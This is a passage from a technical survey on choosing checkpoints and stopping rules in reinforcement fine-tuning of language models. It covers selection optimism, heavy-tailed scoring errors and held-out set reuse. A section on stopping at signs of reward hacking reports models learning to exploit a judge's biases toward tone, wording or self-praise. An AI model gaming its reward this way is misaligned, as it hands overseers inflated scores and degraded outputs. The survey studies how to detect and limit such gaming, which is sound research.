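If the developer assumes the proxy is within 10° of the true reward, training continues until a step raises the proxy reward at less than 17% of the fastest possible rate. The threshold is 50% for 30° and 87% for 60°. Early in training, the policy can move straight in the direction of the proxy. Later, it has to turn aside because an action's probability can't exceed 100%, so the proxy reward rises less per unit of distance. If this gain never recovers, as in the idealized training method that Karwowski and colleagues analyse, stopping at the threshold gives the policy on that path with the best worst-case true reward.

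The rule was tested in mazes, random environments and branching trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule. The rule prevented these falls, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. In most experiments, the true reward would not have fallen anyway, and the rule stops as soon as continuing would lower any possible true reward, even if it would raise nearly all the others.

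Karwowski and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss. If both reward vectors have length 1 and differ by exactly θ, the stopped policy's true reward falls short of the best possible by at most

D − m cos θ,

where D is the greatest distance between any two policies and m is the distance from the starting policy to the stopped one. The limit is tight only if training has already covered most of the available distance.

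The guarantee depends on the developer's choice of the angle θ. If θ is too high, the run stops earlier than necessary, but the true reward still can't fall. If it is too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. In the experiments, the researchers had constructed both rewards, so they could calculate θ. For a learned reward, they suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or from expert judgments, which again requires human judging.

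Nobody can write out the list of numbers for a language model, because it would need an entry for every possible next word after every possible text. Karwowski and colleagues say that sampled behavior can approximate the list, though this may take a lot of computation and be noisy. The distance d from earlier sections is not a substitute. In the toy example, the proxy score rises by about 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations per unit of d in every round. Because that rate never falls, a rule based on it would never stop the run, even though the gold reward peaks at round four.

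### Rewards on the most uncertain questions

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, also avoid a validation set, by reusing the training log. To score a checkpoint, they look back over the training steps just before it. For each question in that window they calculate how uncertain the model was about its own answers. The uncertainty of an answer with T tokens (words or pieces of words) is

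−(1/T) × the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens,

averaged over the eight answers to the question. They keep the most uncertain few percent of the questions, average the training rewards on those, and choose the checkpoint with the highest average. The idea is that progress on hard questions says more about general ability than another success on easy ones.

They trained three models of up to 1 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on each of three sets of mathematics problems. Each run produced ten checkpoints, and they repeated it with three random seeds. Testing the three models on four benchmarks gave 12 comparisons per training set. Their method was best or tied for best in 6, 9 and 5 of the 12 comparisons on the first, second and third training sets. On the second, choosing the checkpoint by reward on a validation set never came first.

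Several details weaken this result. The best percentage of questions to keep varied between models, and Nguyen and colleagues chose it by accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four test benchmarks. For the smallest model it was 3%, which leaves 24 questions for comparing checkpoints, given eight questions per step and a window of 100 steps. Some of the largest gains came on a benchmark of only 50 problems, where one more correct answer raises accuracy by two percentage points.

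A filtering loop already produces what the method needs, which is several scored answers to every question. The developer samples each round's answers before fine-tuning the model in that round, so the answers in round four measure the checkpoint from round three. The developer has to sample once more to judge the last checkpoint.

A bigger limitation is that the method measures the same proxy reward used in training, on a chosen subset of the training questions. The rewards in these experiments came from mathematics problems with checkable answers, which leave less to exploit than a learned reward does. If a learned reward model scores long, confident answers too highly, it may do so on hard questions too, and the method would then favour the checkpoint that exploits this error most.

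### Stopping on signs of reward hacking

A developer who has both a training proxy and a held-out measure can also stop when the two diverge. A gap alone is a poor reason to stop, because it often opens while true quality is still rising. A stricter rule would end the run only when the proxy keeps rising and the held-out measure has fallen several times in a row. This rule fails when both measures have the same error.

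*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the start of reward hacking by two conditions that must hold at the same step. The gap between the proxy and a clean reward must pass a threshold, and so must the share of high-scoring answers that use a known shortcut. The procedure smooths both curves and finds the first step that meets both conditions for each of 12 pairs of thresholds. It then picks the most common step, or the earlier one if there is a tie. The paper uses a fixed procedure because people can't reliably agree on when hacking starts by looking at a noisy curve.

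They use this definition to test detectors, not to stop training. It would be hard to apply in an ordinary run because it needs a clean reward and someone who knows the shortcut well enough to count it. Their results are a warning for anyone who uses patience, because a run that looks healthy in its first rounds may still go wrong. Models learned to exploit biases towards a certain tone or choice of words early in training, but exploited a bias towards self-praise only later.

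*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training. In reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, stopping when the detector flagged reward hacking gave a substantially better model than continuing to train with the same standard reward model. The early-stopped model also beat one trained with a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the models, so the comparison covers only faults that GPT-4 can detect.

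### New questions with the same judge

*PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes its checkpoint selection in unusual detail. The researchers train models to understand implied meaning, such as a remark about a creased shirt that is meant as a request to iron it. The model writes its own practice questions and reference answers. An untrained copy of the model filters these questions and answers, and later judges whether new answers match the references. Training starts with one round of filtering and fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning.

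During reinforcement learning, the researchers save a checkpoint after every update. Four passes through 3,000 questions in batches of 128 give at most about 94 checkpoints. To choose between them, the researchers have the original model write 100 new questions for each of six types of implied meaning, then remove any that also appear in the training data. Every checkpoint answers the remaining questions once, without randomness.

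The judge then assesses each answer, which counts as correct if the judge's probability of "yes" exceeds its probability of "no" by more than 0.8, the same threshold as in training. The researchers select the checkpoint with the most correct answers, or the later one if two tie. Fixing these rules in advance prevents them from picking a checkpoint by its benchmark results.

Park and colleagues state that they select checkpoints by the training reward on held-out questions. The protocol can therefore detect overfitting to the training questions. It can also reject a checkpoint damaged by a bad update, as long as the damage lowers the judge's score. With 600 questions and accuracy around 80%, the margin of error is about ±3 percentage points, so the protocol can identify a clearly bad checkpoint but can't reliably rank good ones.

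The protocol can't detect a fault in the judge. When Park and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with people's on 100 answers, the two matched on 80. People rejected 22% of the answers the judge accepted. If reinforcement learning makes these wrongly accepted answers more common, the selection score will rise along with the training reward. Writing new questions doesn't help, because the same model supplies the questions, the reference answers and the judgments. If it misinterprets a kind of sarcasm, it can write a wrong reference answer and mark a checkpoint's matching answer correct.

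The evidence that the training worked comes from three benchmarks outside the protocol, which have independent answer keys. On these, the 14-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 5.5 percentage points over the original. The judge's errors evidently didn't outweigh the benefits in that run, but the selection score alone couldn't have shown this. To guard against those errors when choosing a checkpoint, a developer could have people write the reference answers for a few hundred selection questions and have a different model or human judges mark the results.

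## Does picking the best-scoring checkpoint inflate its score or harm the model?

In the eight-round example, round five scored best partly because its score was 0.07 too high. Selection optimism is the average amount by which the winning checkpoint's score exceeds what it would score on fresh data.

A checkpoint with an inflated score can still be a good choice. Round five was 0.05 worse than the best round but 0.30 better than the last one. Selection harms the model only if the errors in the scores tend to favour worse checkpoints.

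### How much of the winner's lead is real

Choosing among k checkpoints of one run is best-of-k on the stopping signal, with checkpoints in place of answers. Suppose the checkpoints' true quality has a standard deviation of s, and each score adds an independent error with a standard deviation of σ. If both are normally distributed, the highest score lies on average

m_k √(s² + σ²)

above the mean. Here m_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100.

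As with a noisy reward model, quality accounts for a share s²/(s² + σ²) of any lead in the score, and error accounts for the rest. The winner's lead therefore splits into two parts:

true gain = m_k s² / √(s² + σ²)

optimism = m_k σ² / √(s² + σ²)

The true gain is how much better the best-scoring checkpoint is, on average, than one picked at random. If the scoring errors vary as much as the checkpoints' true quality does, half of the best-scoring checkpoint's lead is real. Larger errors shrink the true gain towards zero but never make it negative. Adding checkpoints increases the true gain and the amount by which the top score overstates quality in the same proportion.

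Decision analysts know this effect from choices between projects, such as different ways to develop an oil field. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that doesn't assume normal distributions or independent errors. The winner's score is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The winner's error (its score minus its true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which is zero on average.

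### Ten equally good checkpoints

Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints on 500 pass-or-fail questions, and every checkpoint has a true accuracy of 50%. The standard error of each score is √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best score will be about 1.54 × 2.2 = 3.4 points too high, and the developer would report 53.4% for a checkpoint whose true accuracy is 50%.

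Developers normally test every checkpoint on the same 500 questions, so the errors in the checkpoints' scores are similar. If the questions happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together and no checkpoint gains an advantage. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, two checkpoints get different results on about 5% of the questions. Only a tenth of the error variance then affects the ranking. The standard deviation of that part is 0.7 points, and picking the best checkpoint inflates its score by 1.1 points on average.

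| Checkpoints compared | Optimism with independent errors (points) | Optimism with errors correlated at 0.9 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.8 |

Scoring every checkpoint on the same questions also improves the choice. Suppose the ten checkpoints' true scores have a standard deviation of one point. If the measurement errors are independent, the chosen checkpoint is on average 0.6 points better than the mean of the ten, and its measured score is 3.1 points too high. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is 1.3 points better and its score is 0.6 points too high. With perfect measurements, it would be 1.5 points better.

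Park and colleagues' protocol compares up to about 94 checkpoints on at most 600 questions. If each checkpoint had an accuracy of 80% and the checkpoints' results on the questions had a correlation of 0.9, the best-scoring of 94 equally good checkpoints would score about 1.3 points too high. The inflation would be smaller if checkpoints only one update apart agreed on more of the questions. The inflation doesn't affect the benchmark results that Park and colleagues report, because they didn't use the benchmarks to choose the checkpoint.

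### Noise alone doesn't favour worse checkpoints

The true gain can't be negative if swapping any two checkpoints' errors gives an equally likely result, whatever distribution the errors follow. Suppose checkpoint A is better than checkpoint B, but some set of errors makes B score highest. If the two swap errors, A gets the error that put B first, and because A is also the better model, it wins. The swapped set is equally likely, so A wins at least as often as B. This holds even if the errors are correlated because the checkpoints were scored on the same questions.

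In the eight-round example, each score has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Over many such runs, the round with the highest score would have an average gold gain of 0.98, compared with 0.85 for a round picked at random and 1.00 for the best round. Its score would average 1.03, overstating that gain by about 0.05. The formula gives only 0.03 because it assumes normally distributed quality, whereas several rounds of this run are nearly tied for best.

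Selection optimism is largest when the choice matters least. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and estimates whose errors had a standard deviation of 1. An error in their program made the optimism look much too small for options that differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the paper, gave new figures:

| Separation Δ | Optimism as first published | Corrected optimism | Chance of picking the best option |
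|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a separation of 1, the decision maker picks the best option nearly three quarters of the time but still overestimates the value of the option chosen by about half a standard deviation.

### Selection compared with keeping the last checkpoint

Beating a randomly picked checkpoint is a low standard, because a developer can just keep the last one. If the model improves throughout training, the last checkpoint will be better than average, and a noisy selection rule may do worse than keeping it. Chang and colleagues tested this on ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from fixed example answers.

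Their 75 runs covered models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most runs trained on mathematics and the rest on common-sense questions. Each run saved 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints. To measure selection optimism, they split the test questions in half, chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this with 200 random splits for each run.

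The chosen checkpoint beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on the half of the data used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to +0.34). Nearly all of the apparent gain therefore came from choosing and scoring the checkpoint on the same data.

This inflation is about the size the formula predicts. If the checkpoints are equally good and their errors correlate at 0.9, choosing among ten on 250 questions at 50% accuracy inflates the chosen checkpoint's score by 1.5 points, and choosing among 11 on 660 questions at 70% accuracy inflates it by 0.9 points. These question counts are about half of each of the researchers' two mathematics tests, but the accuracies and the correlation are assumptions.

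In a separate analysis of 60 mathematics runs, Chang and colleagues chose checkpoints on validation questions and tested them on other questions. They compared three selection rules. The accuracy rule keeps the checkpoint with the most correct answers. The agreement rule needs no answer key: for each question it finds the most common answer among all the run's checkpoints, then keeps the checkpoint that matches those answers most often. The loss rule keeps the checkpoint that gives the highest probability to the reference answers, word by word. The table shows how many percentage points each choice gained over the last checkpoint:

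| Validation examples | Accuracy rule | Agreement rule | Loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.31 | −0.14 | −0.75 |
| 64 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.74 |
| 128 | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| 256 | −0.07 | +0.09 | −0.69 |
| 305 to 313 | +0.01 | +0.15 | −0.70 |

Going from 32 examples to the full set raised test accuracy under the accuracy rule by 0.32 points, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.56. But neither the accuracy rule nor the agreement rule clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. With the full set, the interval for the accuracy rule's difference from the last checkpoint runs from −0.33 to +0.35 points, so a small gain or loss remains possible. Results also varied by set-up, with the accuracy rule beating the last checkpoint in nine of the 19 combinations of model and training method and doing worse in ten.

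The loss rule did worse than keeping the last checkpoint, and extra validation data barely helped, which suggests that the signal is biased rather than noisy. A model can give the reference wording a lower probability while getting more answers right in its own words. A larger validation set makes the loss estimate more precise but doesn't correct this mismatch.

The researchers set the procedure before training began, then repeated the comparison on 12 new common-sense runs. Increasing the validation set from 32 to 1,024 questions improved the accuracy rule's choice by 0.87 points. Its lead over the last checkpoint was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.22.

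Despite these results, selection may still be useful in a filtering loop. The runs had no reward model to exploit, and their learning rate (the size of each training step) shrank steadily towards the end, which tends to make the last checkpoint a strong one. In the toy run, the last of eight rounds has a gain of 0.65, far below the 0.98 average with selection. The agreement rule would be risky in a loop because it would favour an overoptimized checkpoint if most of the saved checkpoints were overoptimized in the same way.

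### Published results under three selection rules

Selection optimism can also distort comparisons between training methods, since researchers often report each method at its best checkpoint. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) shows how much the reporting rule can affect such a comparison. It tests four methods, two new and two older, for choosing where to branch a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. Each method is used to train three models on mathematics and programming separately, for a total of 24 runs.

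The researchers tested each model every 20 training steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average across the benchmarks. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark, which can combine scores from three different checkpoints of the same method, raised the reported average by 0.52 points. Compared with stopping every method at the same fixed step, choosing per benchmark added 1.98 points for the older methods and 1.71 for the new ones. Subtracting the 0.52 points from these gains implies that the rule the researchers used adds about 1.3 points over a fixed step.

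A new method had the highest mathematics average for all three models under every checkpoint-selection rule, so the choice of checkpoint doesn't explain that lead. Smaller differences depended more on the rule. On mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the two new methods scored 23.3% and 22.2% at their best checkpoints but tied at 21.2% at the fixed step. On programming with the Qwen model, an older method moved into first place at the fixed step.

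The recomputation can't show how much of the 1.3 points is real improvement and how much is inflation from picking the best score, because the same benchmarks were used to choose the checkpoints and to report the results. One of those benchmarks has only 30 problems. Separating the two effects would require testing on problems that weren't used to choose the checkpoints.

### Overfitting the validation data

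Selection can do more damage when the developer searches through many settings instead of choosing among a few saved checkpoints. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, demonstrated this with small classifiers. They ran a program on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each that adjusted the classifier's settings step by step to lower its validation error. The validation error fell throughout the search, but the average true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

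In best-of-k with normally distributed errors, adding another checkpoint of the same kind raises the winner's expected quality, and the scores don't affect which checkpoints exist. In a step-by-step search, however, each new candidate is an attempt to beat the last one's score. Once the real improvements run out, the search overoptimizes the validation score by selecting settings that happen to suit the 64 validation examples.

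Cawley and Talbot also found the problem on real data when they compared a classifier with one sensitivity setting for all its inputs to a version with a separate setting for each input. The flexible version can copy the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it would never do worse. It did significantly worse on most of 13 datasets and significantly better on only one. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 inputs, the flexible version had the better validation score but a test error of 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

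Choosing one of ten checkpoints is a very limited search by comparison. The risk grows if the developer also uses the same held-out set to tune the number of answers per question, the filter threshold, the learning rate and the length of fine-tuning.

Cawley and Talbot also argue that low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias when choosing a model. A signal that scores every checkpoint ten points too high ranks them correctly, while an unbiased signal with large random errors often doesn't. When they increased the validation set from 64 to 256 examples, the chosen settings clustered more tightly around the true best ones. Their argument supports using a signal with a constant bias, but not one whose bias changes during the run.

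### Errors that grow during training

Picking the best-scoring checkpoint can be worse than picking one at random when the signal's errors favour later checkpoints and those checkpoints are worse. This can happen when a held-out reward model shares errors with the training proxy. In the earlier toy example with drift c = 0.5, round seven has the highest signal of the eight rounds, but its gold gain is 0.77, compared with an average of 0.85 for a random round. With c = 0.25, round five has the highest signal and a gain of 0.95, so selection is still worthwhile when the drift is mild.

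Errors that grow during training can do harm even if they average zero at every checkpoint. Suppose a run has five early checkpoints with a true accuracy of 60%, which the developer has measured almost exactly. It also has five later ones with a true accuracy of 55%, whose scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. Because only the highest score counts, there is an 84% chance that one of the later checkpoints scores above 60% and is picked. The picked checkpoint's expected true accuracy is 55.8%, compared with 57.5% for a random choice among all ten.

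This can happen if the developer scores later checkpoints on fewer questions to save money. Scoring every checkpoint on the same questions removes most of that problem. The same thing can happen if the scorer becomes less reliable as the model's answers become less like the answers the scorer was trained on. More questions won't help then if the scorer's error shifts the scores of all a checkpoint's answers in the same direction.

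Kwa and colleagues give a mathematical example in which some candidates' scores have errors and others' don't. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. Candidates within one standard deviation of average quality have scores with normally distributed errors of variance 4, and all other scores are exact. The score is right on average at every level of quality, and extreme errors are rare. Yet as the required score rises, nearly all the candidates that reach it come from that middle range and have large errors, so their expected quality falls back to the average.

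### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues' result on independent heavy-tailed errors applies to checkpoints as well as answers. Heavy-tailed errors include far more huge values than normally distributed ones, so the very highest scores come mostly from error, and selecting for high scores gains almost nothing.

A simplified example shows what this would do to checkpoint selection. Suppose scores are exact except that each checkpoint has a 2% chance of a huge overestimate, unrelated to its quality. If at least one checkpoint has such an error, the winner is in effect a random choice. Otherwise, the developer finds the best checkpoint. The expected true gain is m_k × 0.98^k, measured in standard deviations of quality:

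| Checkpoints compared | Chance of at least one huge error | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 10% | 1.05 |
| 14 | 25% | 1.28 |
| 30 | 45% | 1.11 |
| 94 | 85% | 0.37 |

With ordinary noise, more checkpoints always help. Here the gain peaks at about 14 checkpoints and then falls, but never below the gain from choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law.

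Picking the best-scoring checkpoint harms the model only if the scorer's large errors fall mainly on bad checkpoints. For example, training may damage one checkpoint so that it repeats a phrase, and the scorer may give that repetition far too high a score. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse an example of such errors in which the expected quality of candidates scoring above a high threshold m falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1). A larger b means that extreme errors are rarer. With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected quality to a quarter.

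Quality falls faster in the example when extreme errors are rarer, because an error of a given size is then stronger evidence that the candidate is bad. The harm from selection therefore depends on how error relates to quality as well as on how heavy the tail of the error distribution is.

These theorems describe what happens as the threshold rises without limit, but a developer usually chooses among a few dozen checkpoints. Each checkpoint's score is also an average over many questions, which makes extreme errors less likely. A pass rate can't have heavy tails, because each question contributes zero or one. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined didn't appear to have heavy-tailed scores either.

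The risk is greatest with raw reward-model scores, which may have no upper limit. In an average over 300 answers, one answer overrated by 30 standard deviations raises the checkpoint's score by 0.1, which is more than the difference between any two of rounds three, four and five in the toy run. Capping the scores or counting how often a checkpoint's answer beats a reference answer limits the influence of any one answer. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the worst outcomes, though a cap also hides differences between candidates if real quality has extreme values.

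### Correcting the winner's score

The simplest correction is to retest the chosen checkpoint on new questions. A set of 500 gives an unbiased estimate, with a margin of error of about ±4.4 points at 50% accuracy. Testing the last checkpoint on the same new questions shows whether choosing an earlier one helped. The difference between their scores has a margin of only about ±2 points if the two checkpoints get different results on 5% of the questions.

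Smith and Winkler recommend a statistical correction that needs no new data. The developer treats each score as a noisy estimate and moves it towards the average of all the scores:

corrected score = average + s²/(s² + σ²) × (score − average).

If the assumptions about s and σ are right, the winner's corrected score is no longer too high on average. For ten equally good checkpoints, s is zero and every corrected score equals the average. Ben-Haim objects that the decision maker has to get the underlying distributions from somewhere. A developer can estimate σ from the number of questions and s from how much more the scores vary than σ alone would produce, but ten checkpoints give only a rough estimate of s.

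When all the scores are equally noisy, the correction changes the reported score but not which checkpoint scores highest. When some are noisier than others, it can also change which checkpoint is chosen. In the example with five precise scores and five noisy ones, quality has a standard deviation of 2.5 points around an average of 57.5%. The correction shrinks the noisy scores so much that a later checkpoint would have to get every question right to match the early ones.

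*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) presents a more elaborate correction of this type. In simulations and evaluations at Meta, it reduced the bias in winners' estimates more than existing methods, even when the data substantially violated its assumptions.

The simple correction can't remove a bias that grows during training, because it assumes each checkpoint's errors average to zero. New questions don't remove that bias either if the same flawed scorer marks the answers.

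## What changes when the same signal picks a checkpoint in every round?

Picking one checkpoint from a finished run doesn't change the run. But if a developer picks a checkpoint at the end of every round and uses it to generate the next round's training data, the stopping signal influences what the model learns, even though it still isn't used to compute gradients or filter answers.

### How the choice reaches the training data

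Suppose the developer saves five checkpoints while fine-tuning in round two. A held-out reward model scores them on 500 held-out questions, and checkpoint C scores highest. In round three, C answers the training questions, the training proxy filters its answers, and the developer fine-tunes on those that pass. With a different 500 questions, checkpoint B might have scored highest, and round three would have used B's answers. The training data therefore depend on the held-out questions, even though they don't include any of them.

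They also depend on the held-out model's own errors. These tend to average out when the held-out model is only used to monitor a run, but picking the highest-scoring checkpoint selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose the held-out model slightly overrates bulleted lists and the training proxy's score doesn't depend on them. The checkpoint that writes the most lists is then slightly more likely to be picked. If it is, its answers put more lists into the next round's training data, the next five checkpoints vary around that higher level, and the one with the most lists again has the advantage.

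As a rough example, suppose the five checkpoints in a round differ in gold reward with a standard deviation of 0.02, and in the held-out model's own error by the same amount. Suppose also that both differences carry over in full to the next round. Each selection then adds about 0.016 to the gold reward and 0.016 to the error. After six rounds, selection has raised the gold reward by 0.10 and the held-out score by 0.20. Selection was worthwhile, but only half of the increase in the held-out score is real, and a larger set of questions would not change that proportion.

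### Continuing from the checkpoint or restarting

The developer can fine-tune C further on its own filtered answers, or restart from the original model and train it on C's answers. In both designs, the held-out questions influence the next model only through the choice of C. The next model learns from C's answers either way, but it inherits C's weights only if training continues from C.

A model that continues training from C inherits all of C's weights, and with them knowledge that the training questions don't test. If C won because it happened to know two facts needed for the held-out questions, the next model will probably know them too and start with the same advantage. A restarted model learns only from C's filtered answers. It will lose the two facts unless they come up in training, but it will learn to write lists, because lists appear in answers to many kinds of questions. Restarting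 should therefore remove an advantage due to luck with particular questions more effectively than one due to a bias in the scorer. This is an inference. Wolf and colleagues found restarts more reliable for recovering from overoptimization, but they did not study a separate stopping signal.

The total score inflation depends heavily on how much of one round's luck carries over to the next. If each round has five equally good checkpoints with 50% accuracy, tested on 500 questions with errors correlated at 0.9, picking the one with the highest score inflates that score by 0.8 percentage points. After six rounds, the inflation is 4.9 points if the whole advantage carries over each time, 1.6 points if half does, and still 0.8 points if none does.

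The held-out score is also an incomplete guide to which checkpoint should generate the next round's data. A later checkpoint can score higher but produce worse training data because its answers vary less.

### Counting the choices

With five checkpoints in each of six rounds, the developer trains and scores 30 models. But each round starts from the checkpoint picked in the previous one, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible final checkpoints. In general, using the held-out set to pick one of m checkpoints in each of T rounds selects one of up to m^T paths.

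A choice among m options can carry at most log m nats of information about the held-out set. This is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the choice reduces uncertainty about the held-out data. The limits add across rounds, so the choices from T rounds together carry at most T log m nats.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, turned such a count into a limit on selection optimism. If a choice carries I nats about a set of n questions, the chosen option's score is too high on average by at most

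σ√(2I/n).

The bound requires the score on a single question to have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The proof uses the fact that shifting the average of such a score upward by Δ takes at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats of information, so a choice that carries little information about the noise can't favour lucky scores by much.

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved the same bound for any number of options, even infinitely many, and showed that it covers a series of steps that reuse the same data. For scores between 0 and 1, such as right or wrong, σ is at most 0.5. With 500 questions, the bound gives these ceilings:

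| How the developer chooses | Information, at most (nats) | Ceiling on optimism (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Once, among 10 checkpoints | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Once, among 30 checkpoints, after the last round | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| In each of six rounds, among 5 checkpoints | 9.7 | 9.8 |

The last two rows involve the same number of scored checkpoints, but the ceiling is higher when the developer chooses in every round because each choice determines which checkpoints later rounds produce.

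These are upper bounds, and typical optimism is lower. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints with independent errors inflates the score by 3.4 points, compared with the bound of 4.8. If the errors correlate at 0.9, the inflation is only 1.1 points. In the eight-round toy run, where σ is about 1 and n is 300, the bound for one choice is 0.12 and the actual optimism was about 0.05.

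The ceiling falls when one checkpoint is clearly better, because the choice then depends little on which held-out set was drawn. Suppose the same one of ten checkpoints would win on 95% of possible held-out sets, and the other nine would share the remaining 5% equally. The choice then carries 0.31 nats of information about the held-out set, and the ceiling drops from 4.8 to 1.8 points. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates, one of them truly better than the rest, and found that both the ceiling and the actual bias shrank as its advantage grew.

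The count of T log m also assumes that the developer uses the scores only to pick checkpoints. A developer who also uses the scores to change the learning rate or the filter threshold passes more information from them into training.

Most importantly, the bound covers only sampling error, the difference between a score on these 500 questions and the score the same judge would give on an unlimited supply of similar ones. With a million questions, the bound for six rounds of five checkpoints is 0.2 points, but a judge that overrates lists would still overrate them.

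### Exact scores reveal more than choices

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show how badly a reused test set can mislead when someone tries to exploit it. They study machine learning competitions where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard.

Suppose someone submits 300 random answer sheets for 500 yes-or-no questions and sees each sheet's score. By luck, the best sheet will get about 56% right. About 150 sheets will score slightly above 50%, and answering each question by majority vote among them gives about 67%, though the combined sheet would still get only 50% on new questions.

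With k submissions, this attack inflates the score by an amount that grows with √(k/n), compared with only √((log k)/n) for picking the best submission. A filtering loop is not a deliberate attack, but a developer who averages the weights of the best-scoring checkpoints does something loosely similar, although real checkpoints differ in quality as well as luck.

### The reusable holdout

Statisticians call data reuse adaptive when earlier results influence what the analyst tests next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, include checking a stopping condition among the ordinary practices that reuse a held-out set in this way. They designed a procedure called Thresholdout that answers many such queries while revealing little about the held-out data. It works as follows:

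1. The developer sets a threshold, for example one percentage point, and a budget B. The procedure adds a small random amount to the threshold.
2. For each checkpoint, the procedure calculates the average score on the training questions and on the held-out questions.
3. If the two averages differ by no more than the threshold, to which the procedure adds fresh noise for every query, it reports the training score. The developer learns only that the two are close.
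4. If they differ by more, the procedure reports the held-out score plus a little noise. It then reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget runs out, the procedure stops answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single held-out question. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of queries that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size.

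But the guarantee is of little use for a small loop. Suppose a developer wants 30 answers that are all accurate to within five points with 95% confidence. Even with a budget of one, the theorem requires about 4.8 million held-out questions. If the developer uses the scores only to pick one of five checkpoints in each of six rounds, a bound that covers all 19,530 models the run could have produced gives the same accuracy with about 2,700 questions. Thresholdout's guarantee has to hold against any analyst, including one who runs the majority-vote attack, and it becomes useful only with far more queries than a loop makes.

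Thresholdout also compares training scores with held-out scores. A filtering loop repeatedly trains on the training questions, so the gap between the two scores would soon exceed the threshold and use up the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the score compared with the held-out score can come from any source, so a developer could run routine checks on a second set of questions not used in training and keep the protected set for confirming the results. Neither arrangement reveals errors in the judge, because the same judge scores both sets.

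Russo and Zou analyse a simpler scheme that adds noise to every score, with more noise for later scores. In the worst case, the error of the kth score then grows as k^(1/4), compared with √k when scores are reported without noise. By the 30th score, the error has grown by a factor of 2.3 instead of 5.5, ignoring constants.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, is much easier to apply. It reports a new submission's score, rounded, only if that score beats the best so far by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score. This hides small chance differences from the participant. The error of the reported best score grows at most in proportion to the cube root of log(kn)/n, even if the participant chooses every submission in response to earlier feedback.

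A second version calculates the margin from the results. It takes the standard deviation s of the per-question differences between the new submission and the previous best, and requires an improvement of more than s/√n, where n is the number of questions. If two checkpoints get different results on 5% of 500 questions, the margin is one percentage point. Blum and Hardt describe this significance test as a heuristic, because the usual theory doesn't hold when submissions depend on earlier feedback.

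If the Ladder were used in a filtering loop, the developer would carry a new checkpoint forward only if it beats the current one by the margin. If none does, the developer can sample again from the current checkpoint or stop, so the Ladder is also a stopping rule.

The Ladder's margin can reject real improvements. In the eight-round toy run, the held-out score rose from 0.96 in round two to 1.02 in round five, a difference of 0.06. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin is about 0.085, so the Ladder keeps round two, which has a gold gain of 0.90, instead of round five, which has 0.95. Scoring both checkpoints on the same questions helps here too, because it correlates their errors. With a correlation of 0.9, the margin shrinks to about 0.027 and the Ladder accepts round five.

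### Heavily reused test sets have held up well

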